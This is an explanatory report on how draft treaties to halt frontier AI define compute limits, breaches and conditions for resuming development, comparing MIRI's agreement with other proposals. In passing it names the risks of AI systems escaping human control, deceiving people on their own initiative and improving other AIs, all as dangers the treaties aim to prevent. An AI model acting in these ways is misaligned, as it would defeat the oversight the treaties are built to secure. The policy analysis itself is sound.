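# How draft treaties to halt frontier AI define a breach and the conditions for resuming

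## What the draft treaties are and what a precise term must settle

Draft treaties to halt frontier AI are model agreements under which states would stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and advocacy groups wrote them between 2023 and 2026, and none is in force. Their main target is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many of the drafters expect it to escape human control if companies build it with present methods. Some drafts would ban training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Others would let development continue under supervision, or until a regulator finds the danger too great.

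The drafters want a treaty because they doubt that any country would halt frontier AI development alone. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Its *Summary* (2026) describes a coordination problem in which no state gains from a rogue AI, but each fears falling behind its rivals. This rivalry also makes the treaty's wording important. If the United States suspects a secret training run in China, or the reverse, the text must make clear whether such a run would be a breach and who may rule on the complaint.

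### The documents and their status

Three of the eight main documents contain treaty articles, the numbered clauses that states could sign. The other five describe a treaty, or the controls it would impose, in ordinary prose.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the earliest of these drafts, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, in 2023. Its thirteen articles centre on a global compute cap, a limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train a model. The text is short and leaves much to later talks. For instance, the states that join promise to negotiate an international agency, but the treaty does not create one. In 2024 ControlAI, a London campaign group that Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for a long halt and the institutions to maintain it. The plan contains no treaty articles.

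Five more documents came out in 2025. *Keep the Future Human* is an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It revises a 2023 essay that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites as a case for never building AI beyond certain levels. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024 and then set it out in a paper by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors. The treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, order a pause when they judge the risk unacceptable. The paper recommends provisions without drafting articles, and the Observatory fairly describes the result as "the contours of a possible treaty". Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues then proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a regime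 for cutting off access to the computation that dangerous models need. Their report covers mechanisms and regulation, and it also contains no treaty articles.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The drafters offer it as an illustration, admit that they are not well versed in international law, and expect that real governments would spread its contents over several treaties.

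MIRI published its own agreement two months later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) kept the fifteen-article plan and most of the book draft's wording, but changed who governs. The book's draft creates an agency under a fifteen-member council that votes. In MIRI's agreement, an Executive Council makes the final decisions. It starts with two members, the United States and China, who must agree, and it oversees the technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The agreement starts with these two countries because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

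Neither of these longer texts is ready for signature. Both have bracketed notes where an annex would have to supply a definition or a method, and both sets of drafters describe many of their numbers as best guesses. Scher and colleagues also outline a six-stage process in which the agreement comes fourth, after joint declarations, confidential disclosures and trials of inspection methods. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the paper under the same title in July 2026, on a proceedings site of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, they still wrote that the political will did not exist.

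The latest of the eight documents, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also dates from July 2026. It presents its proposal, "Plan A", as a story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, companies in several countries then advance slowly and in the open, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors recommend the deal and forecast only its consequences. The main text has no treaty articles, so MIRI's agreement appears to be the newest draft that has them.

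No government appears to have taken up any of these texts, though legislators have moved closer to the idea. Bills in the United States and Britain seek to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back such a ban, and the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The American bill closest to a treaty, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence at home and make it US policy to pursue international agreements against it abroad, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It does not choose a treaty text. Also in September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. *Statement* (Aguirre,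 2026) welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions to go with them.

### Training, FLOP and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts them. The computer runs the model on data, measures the error, changes the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. Post-training is further training after the first large run. Inference is running a finished model, which leaves its parameters unchanged. MIRI's agreement mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models.

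The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. MIRI's agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. AI chips are processors that perform many of these steps in parallel. Their speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is a rate, whereas the limit on training runs applies to the total number of operations.

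A limit on the size of a chip cluster supports a limit on training because a small enough cluster would take impractically long to exceed the training limit. MIRI's agreement measures computing capacity in units of NVIDIA's H100 chip, with one H100-equivalent defined as 989 trillion FLOP per second at standard 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s together reach about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles that speed, but a real run gets perhaps half of the hardware's theoretical speed, so the two corrections cancel. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take the same chips a hundred times longer, or about two years.

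FLOP serves as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A developer can estimate the computation in advance and report it. The estimate is informative because growth in computation has been the main source of more capable AI in recent years. Others can also partly check it, since frontier training needs thousands of costly, specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC's factories depend on.

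Training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and fall below the 10^24 limit soon afterwards. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Finke concludes that a compute cap does not pause AI development at all, even if it is set below the size of ordinary runs, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting some research as well and letting the Coalition Technical Body change the thresholds.

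### A halt, a breach, a resumption and an ending

People may mean different events by "ending the pause" or "triggering the treaty". A halt begins when the limits become binding. A breach occurs when a party, meaning a state that has joined the treaty, violates an obligation. Development resumes when someone with the power to do so allows halted work to continue. The treaty ends when its obligations lapse for all parties. A draft can define one of these events precisely without defining the others.

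A company in a state that has joined MIRI's agreement might declare a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban but large enough to require approval. American and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing. Halfway through, monitoring detects worrying abilities, and the Coalition Technical Body orders a pause. Nobody has broken a rule yet. If the company keeps training and its government lets it, the state is in breach. If the company stops and the technical body later judges the run safe, the run resumes, but the ban above 10^24 FLOP doesn't change. If the government decides to leave the agreement, it can do so with twelve months' notice. It must then export or disable its large chip clusters, and the agreement stays in force for the remaining members.

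The drafts differ on when a halt starts, and one leaves the date open. MIRI's agreement gives each party 120 days after the agreement enters into force to bring large chip clusters into declared sites, but no article sets the date of entry into force. Miotti and Wasil's treaty, though much less detailed, enters into force 60 days after the second state deposits its ratification. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the trigger (the event that starts a halt) is a finding by the safety institutes. Signing the treaty would bring oversight, but development would continue until the institutes made that finding.

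The conditions for resuming development also overlap with those for ending the agreement. Finke separates relaxation conditions, which allow a higher compute cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently, and treats the second as a special case of the first. This makes sense because a cap raised far enough restrains nobody. But most agreements would spend most of their duration between the initial cap and termination, with the limit rising in steps. Past treaties offer few models for such conditions. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for deciding that its purpose had been achieved. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. The articles of MIRI's agreement follow that pattern, with unlimited duration and a right of withdrawal.

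### Five questions for a treaty term

In this report, a term is precise if two governments that distrust each other could apply it and get the same answer. To make that possible, the term must specify what to measure, in what unit, who measures it, by what deadline, and who settles disagreements. Treaty drafters have long favoured numbers for this reason. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and note that such caps prevent disputes over what qualitative language means.

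Article V of MIRI's agreement contains an example of each kind of drafting. Paragraph 5 requires every party to give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its covered chip clusters (sets of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents) within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Paragraph 2 allows smaller stocks of chips to stay outside monitored sites, but requires the parties to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to detect anyone who assembles small stocks into a large cluster.

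| Question | The chip register (paragraph 5) | Small stocks of chips (paragraph 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone measure? | Chip clusters above a set size | The reasonableness of a state's efforts |
| In what unit? | H100-equivalents | None |
| Who measures? | Each party counts its own clusters; inspectors can check | No one in particular |
| By what deadline? | 120 days after entry into force, with updates at least every 90 days | None |
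| Who decides a dispute? | The Executive Council | The Executive Council |

If a party's register has not arrived by day 121, the party is indisputably late. But suppose a trader buys three lots of eight H100s from three dealers and wires all 24 chips together in one building, well over the limit. The government had told dealers to keep records of such sales but never read them. Its lawyers would say it had made reasonable efforts, a rival's lawyers would disagree, and the paragraph does not settle the question. The Executive Council could still rule, but it would first have to invent a standard.

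Scher and colleagues deliberately left the term vague. They considered a stricter rule, under which states would register and track every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent, but left it out because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the large clusters, and because they count on whistleblowers to report new ones. They may be right, but their choice shifts the risk of a dispute to the chips that nobody has listed.

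Even the register leaves more unsettled than its row of answers suggests. The agreement sets a 120-day deadline but does not fix the date from which it runs. The deadline also settles only whether a list arrived on time. Inspectors and intelligence services would have to determine whether the list is complete, and a state with something to hide would presumably still submit one on time.

A precise term can still be a poor one. A FLOP limit does well on all five questions but can miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the limit. Finke finds a similar tension in the conditions for lifting a limit, where conditions that are easier to verify tend to reveal less about the actual risk. Finke ranks accuracy above ease of verification. A fixed expiry date shows why, since it is easy to verify but will arrive whether or not AI has become any safer.

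## Drafts that ban training above a fixed limit

The case for a fixed limit on training computation is that it applies before training begins, when a model's abilities are hard to predict. A treaty that banned dangerous abilities instead could catch a model only after someone had built and tested it. By then, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the model may be impossible to contain.

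Developers have one forecasting method, "scaling laws", which relate the computation in a training run to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A company can train several small models, plot their losses and extend the curve to predict the loss of a much larger one. MIRI sees two obstacles to using these forecasts to set a treaty limit. Loss does not show whether a model could help design a weapon or do AI research, and benchmark scores that track loss may be a poor guide to performance on real work. The forecasts also depend on algorithms and data staying the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt froze them.

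Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, objects that tests on finished models need complete lists of dangerous abilities and of the scenarios in which they might appear, and that nobody has either list. People still discover new abilities long after a company has released a model to millions of users. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early because, once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more invasive measures.

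The limit should also include a safety margin, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison supports stopping early but doesn't show where to set the limit. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's agreement both start the ban at 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre's essay starts it at 10^27, a thousand times higher. Much of the difference comes from which other safeguards the drafters trust to keep AI safe.

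### The 2023 treaty's two thresholds

Article II of Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty obliges each state to prohibit AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, and to regulate systems above a Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they are following appropriate safeguards, such as security rules, estimates of the probability of an accident, or outside audits. The treaty sets no duties based on computation for systems below 10^21 FLOP.

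Besides training, states must prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the threshold, and no article exempts existing models. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate MIRI cites, so the draft, read literally, would have required states to withdraw it.

A separate paragraph prohibits "human-level" AI, however much computation was used to train it. The treaty defines this as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, without restriction to a narrow domain. Yet Miotti wrote the same year that current systems already matched or beat people on a variety of intellectual tasks, and cited GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. One government could argue that the paragraph already outlawed GPT-4, and another could answer that exams are too narrow a sample. The treaty contains no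 test to settle the dispute, so in practice enforcement would depend mostly on the computation limit.

Miotti gives several grounds for choosing 10^24 FLOP. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI in the 2020s. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Most AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti describes as around the size of ChatGPT. These reasons support a limit somewhere near the frontier of 2023, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. Miotti also warns that a threshold set too low would let someone build human-level AI outside official control, but that is the danger of a threshold set too high.

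The Danger Threshold is low enough that it could affect university labs. At the training speed worked out earlier, 16 H100s would pass 10^21 FLOP in under 18 hours, and MIRI notes that a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about that size. The burden on such a lab would depend on what its regulator demands. Miotti wants developers in the regulated band to prove that their systems are safe, for instance by showing that a model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, but concedes that experts do not know how to prove this. A regulator who took the demand literally would in effect ban training in this band too. The treaty's wording is milder and lets each state decide which safeguards are appropriate.

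Both numbers are starting values. Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and Article VI would later give responsibility for both thresholds to an international agency that the parties promise to negotiate. Until that agency exists, the parties would have to agree on any change among themselves, and the treaty has no voting rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the paper containing the draft, names the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention among its models. The draft defers these decisions much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

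### Whether to exempt a joint laboratory

Miotti paired the compute cap with an exemption that is not in the treaty itself. A Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only body allowed to develop AI above the moratorium threshold. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI.) The idea comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes making advanced AI research illegal everywhere else. The consortium's staff would have security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network.

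The argument for MAGIC is that companies competing to build human-level AI have little time to study how to control it, whereas a single laboratory without rivals could take as long as it needed. MAGIC would also let governments pursue the benefits of advanced AI together, which might make them more willing to give up their own projects. Other drafters have proposed similar bodies with different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the paper behind the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, compares MAGIC with several of them, including Tolga Bilge's proposal for a joint laboratory that alone could train models using 10^23 FLOP or more.

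The consortium's exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument for the cap, which is that nobody knows how to control models trained above it. If nobody can control a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, moving the project into a secure international building does not change that. If governments set the cap so low that exceeding it is probably harmless, each will ask why its own scientists may not do so. If they set it at the point where training becomes dangerous, the consortium will face the same danger when it exceeds the cap.

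Miotti's partial answer is that the consortium would build powerful systems only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. This condition makes the exemption more like a rule for resuming development, and its strength depends on the quality of the evidence. But the consortium would help judge that evidence and would also set the threshold that binds everyone else, and if it were eager to start work, it would have an interest in both decisions.

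The treaty leaves unclear whether its future agency could develop AI above the limit. Article VI gives the agency the task of researching highly powerful AI systems, but the ban in Article II has no exception for it. The country hosting the agency's laboratory would have promised to prohibit all development above the limit.

MIRI's agreement contains no joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues reject a global development project as an alternative to a halt because no one, including an international body, knows how to give advanced AI human values. But they include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. A joint laboratory would then come after the research on control, whereas MAGIC would do that research itself.

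### Banning kinds of AI in *A Narrow Path*

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes ControlAI's plan as more centralised than his own. He says it would channel all frontier development through a single international entity and rely more on bans of particular kinds of AI than on graduated restrictions.

*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. In "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent AI they cannot control, with the aim that no one builds superintelligence for 20 years. In "Stability", they add international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not undo those measures. In "Flourishing", researchers learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design.

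One of the plan's conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". The notes to the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* name the dangers of self-improving and "unbounded" AI, meaning AI with no reliable limit on what it can do. Bans of this kind cover a case that a compute cap misses, since a fairly small model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of other models without crossing a FLOP limit.

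They are also much harder to apply. Aguirre observes that AI already contributes more and more to its own improvement. If an engineer asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code, one AI has arguably improved another. A government that wanted to tolerate this would call it ordinary programming, while a rival would call it a breach. A precise condition would have to specify how much help is too much and who measures it, but unlike training compute, this kind of help has no unit.

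### Aguirre's caps on training and running

Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and forbid anyone to run an AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Reporting to a regulator would begin at 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^18 FLOP per second of running. When he published the essay in March 2025, no existing model had been trained with as much computation as the cap allows. He acknowledges that a larger or smaller number may prove better as researchers learn how ability grows with computation.

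The speed cap has no counterpart in MIRI's three limits. It addresses the period after training, when an operator can add chips to make a model work faster. Aguirre worries about systems that think hundreds of times faster than people, which a training limit alone would not prevent. The cap is high, since 10^20 FLOP per second is roughly the theoretical speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster at that speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days and 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, in under three hours.

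Aguirre sets such high caps because they are meant to stop superintelligence, while for AGI he relies mainly on liability and licensing. He concedes that a compute limit is imprecise and, unless quite low, probably would not stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without fault, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system lacks one of the three properties or is safe and controllable, or by staying at or below a tenth of the caps.

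National authorities would license the riskier systems in tiers. A developer would need approval of a safety and security plan before training a system that is strong in all three properties. Before releasing it, the developer would need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. A company could therefore train an AGI before making the full case that the AGI was safe. MIRI wants to rule this out because it fears that a dangerous model may escape control before its release.

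The two proposals therefore differ on whether regulators can manage training between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because a licensing office knows no more than anyone else about how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Aguirre would answer that a developer who cannot make the safety case does not get the licence, and that the threat of liability will discourage companies from trying. That threat deters a cautious company more than one that expects to win an enormous market before any court rules.

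Aguirre's caps would be easier to introduce. He would start with a request from the US government that companies stop planning runs above 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover firms that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips, and the government could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. Mandatory registration of large runs would come next, and then a treaty with China and other chip-making states. The treaty's agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

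### MIRI's three limits

MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP.

The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately lower than the compute used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues compare it with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The related DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect far more developers than the few companies at the frontier.

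MIRI does not think that the models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. It sets the limit below them because developers will get more out of each FLOP by the time the agreement takes effect, which it imagined as one to two years away. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 3 × 10^24 after a year and 9 × 10^24 after two. A permitted run could therefore equal DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and MIRI believes that recent progress has been much faster than threefold. The limit looks severe largely because it allows for this delay. It still assumes that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms available when the agreement starts, which MIRI calls a gamble.

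The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training covers models that people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from using them. It can stop large modifications, so the agreement treats any new training of an older model as post-training. The limit is about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Smaller changes, such as adapting an old model to a company's documents, would remain legal, but those above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. This is far more lenient towards existing models than Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession and use.

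The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP is low enough for inspectors to see what developers are learning to do with little computation, although models of that size have so far seemed harmless. A developer who wants to exceed it must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors who review the code might notice a better algorithm that someone had discovered secretly. The threshold is also high enough that hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, since that would take 16 H100s running for a week. MIRI acknowledges a second gamble, that secret research will not make superintelligence possible below 10^22 FLOP, where training is not monitored.

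The low limits also make enforcement harder. MIRI points out that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24, though it gave this consideration little weight. It also doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. A lower limit would still give more protection than a higher one if it were enforced.

The exact limits matter because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond them aims at superintelligence. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it relies on a presumption because nobody could safely test for that ability. An accuser would need to prove the size of the run and the lack of authorisation, but not what the developer intended.

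Existing laws set their thresholds much higher. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to frontier models above 10^26. MIRI's ban begins at a tenth of the European number and a hundredth of the Californian one. The laws impose duties such as safety reports but allow training to continue, so their thresholds don't show which runs lawmakers consider too dangerous to permit. Still, a government with either law that adopted MIRI's limits would be banning some models that fall below its current threshold.

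### Exceptions for medicine, cars and safety tests

Article IV of MIRI's agreement lets the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

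Medicine may rarely need the exception. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. That would put it well below 10^22 FLOP. Self-driving cars could be a harder case, because Aguirre thinks that coping with almost anything that happens on a road requires extensive knowledge of the world. As a driving model acquires more general knowledge, it becomes more like the models the agreement is meant to prevent.

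The article gives the Director-General no criteria for judging whether an activity is safe. A government could apply for an exception by describing a large general model as a medical assistant, and the main safeguard would be its rival's veto. The rival could also veto a harmless cancer model for trade reasons. Scher and colleagues rely on the two governments to use good judgment in both cases.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty makes no exceptions based on what a model is for. Miotti expects useful applications such as cancer detection to stay below the thresholds because they do not depend on ever larger models. Aguirre's draft exempts narrow systems from strict liability but not from the caps, which countries can agree to raise.

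### Cost and political distance

The most obvious objection to MIRI's limits is that no government is close to accepting them. They would outlaw repeating training runs that companies have already completed, apparently without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up useful abilities and the American lead in AI, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Under Aguirre's cap, by contrast, companies in 2025 would only have had to forgo runs larger than any they had done.

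MIRI's supporters can reply that much of AI's benefit would survive, because people could keep using existing models. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained larger ones. Webb's estimate fits Aguirre's proposal better than MIRI's, because he assumed that developers could keep training models of that size and fine-tune them freely. MIRI's agreement would forbid new training runs of that size and cap fine-tuning.

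Scher and colleagues base their own reply on the size of the danger. Governments impose strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent chance of extinction and would kill far fewer people. If the 10 percent figure is right, the costs of their proposal look small. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so most gave less. Even a 1 percent risk would justify a great deal of expense, though a sceptic could then ask whether Aguirre's cheaper package would remove most of that risk.

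MIRI responds to doubts about political feasibility by arguing that governments often lack the will for a policy until events suddenly create it. A near miss with an AI system or a surge of public support might do so, and a finished draft would then save time. MIRI also proposes starting with steps that place little burden on governments. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking the chips on its own territory. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs in advance. They would negotiate verifiable limits and test inspection methods only after taking these steps.

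This slower route makes agreement more plausible, but it outlaws no training run until near the end of the process. Meanwhile, factories produce more chips, secret facilities become more likely, and each FLOP yields more capability. Scher and colleagues give these as reasons to act soon. Negotiators who took this route might have to start from lower limits than those in the draft.

| Text | What it bans | What it allows under conditions | Exceptions to the ban |
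|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI of any size | Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards | None in the treaty; Miotti would exempt MAGIC |
| *A Narrow Path* | Kinds of AI, including AIs that improve other AIs | Frontier development through one international entity | That entity's own work |
| Aguirre | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running above 10^20 FLOP per second | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second; licences by level of risk | None unless countries agree to lift the cap |
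| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Runs above 10^22 FLOP, with approval and monitoring | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medicine and other uses judged safe |
| EU AI Act | Nothing on the basis of FLOP | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Not applicable |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing on the basis of FLOP | Extra duties above 10^26 FLOP | Not applicable |

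## Drafts that halt on a condition or slow development

Governments that would refuse MIRI's limits today might still sign a treaty that restricts them only once AI becomes dangerous. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended such "if-then commitments", which take effect if tests find specified abilities in a frontier model. The Existential Risk Observatory based its Conditional AI Safety Treaty on this idea. It conceded in TIME that year that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, since human-level AI may be far off and the technology can do a lot of good. It still wanted the rules in place early, because another breakthrough like the transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months of training.

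People can sign a conditional treaty without first agreeing on when the danger will come. The South China Morning Post's *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* describes this as a solution to disagreement over timing, since some executives and academics expect human-level AI in two or three years, while sceptics think it could take a decade. A sceptic who signs expects to give up very little for years, whereas a fixed ban would also rule out training runs that seem harmless to them.

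Proposals to slow development, by contrast, bind states at once but let them keep improving AI, and so keep much of the economic gain. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describes spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The idea has some support in the industry. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

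### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty would regulate development above a compute threshold, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* doesn't specify the threshold in FLOP. It leaves AI safety institutes to set and revise the figure and to decide how compute is counted. The institutes may also add measures other than compute. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest could cover a well-equipped university lab, while the highest could cover only large companies, so a government would sign without knowing whom the treaty would regulate. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the compute used for post-training and inference.

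Above the threshold, the treaty requires audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. Model audits consist of evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Public bodies such as the safety institutes would run some of the evaluations at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could check how well a company protects its models from theft, how it manages risk and whether its staff put safety first. The provisions do not state what happens if a company fails a private audit.

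If the institutes determine that a model poses an "unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states in the treaty must ensure that its development pauses. This is narrower than the earlier plan in TIME, under which countries would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. If one company's model failed its evaluation, a competitor a month behind would have to stop under the earlier plan, but could apparently continue under the later one until the institutes had judged its own model.

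Neither version defines an unacceptable risk. The Observatory's article suggests that a developer might have to show that the risk of losing control is below 0.002 percent a year, which it describes as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. But Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of keeping the risk of reactor core damage below 0.01 percent a year. The treaty's provisions let the institutes demand a safety case showing that risks stay below "quantified levels", but don't specify those levels.

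A number would help only if someone could measure the risk. Reactor engineers can draw on records of how parts fail, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a test can significantly alter a model's score, and they quote the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Two competent institutes could therefore reach different findings about the same model.

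The treaty also depends on institutes trusting each other. Researchers cited in the paper expect that an institute may get the access and security clearance needed for the most sensitive tests only in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. China had no official national institute when the paper came out, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Washington would worry most about a Chinese body judging a Chinese company's model, and the treaty has no rule for what happens if an American institute disagrees with the result.

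### The Compute Pause Button's trigger

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject the kind of trigger the Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on. Like Miotti, they object that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, and they prefer a limit on computation.

A limit on computing power can be set in several ways, such as by capping the total FLOP of a training run or the FLOP per second of a cluster. Memory speed also matters, because chips sit idle when data arrives too slowly. For example, a chip might be able to perform 1,000 trillion arithmetic steps per second while its memory handles only 5 trillion operations per second. It would reach full speed only on tasks with at least 200 arithmetic steps per memory operation. On a task with 50, it would run at a quarter of that speed. Slow connections between chips can hold back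 large clusters in a similar way.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use FLOP or FLOP per second as the trigger, and memory and connection speeds for secondary checks. This makes sense for a treaty, since a memory-based measure could put the same cluster above the limit for one task and below it for another. They mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second as figures common in regulatory proposals, but do not commit to either.

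Regulators would still use evaluations to adjust the limit, lowering it when a new model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests but needs less computation. If the adjustment were proportional, a model that needed a third of the computation would lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no formula and leave the choice of tests to further research, proposing a large safety margin in the meantime.

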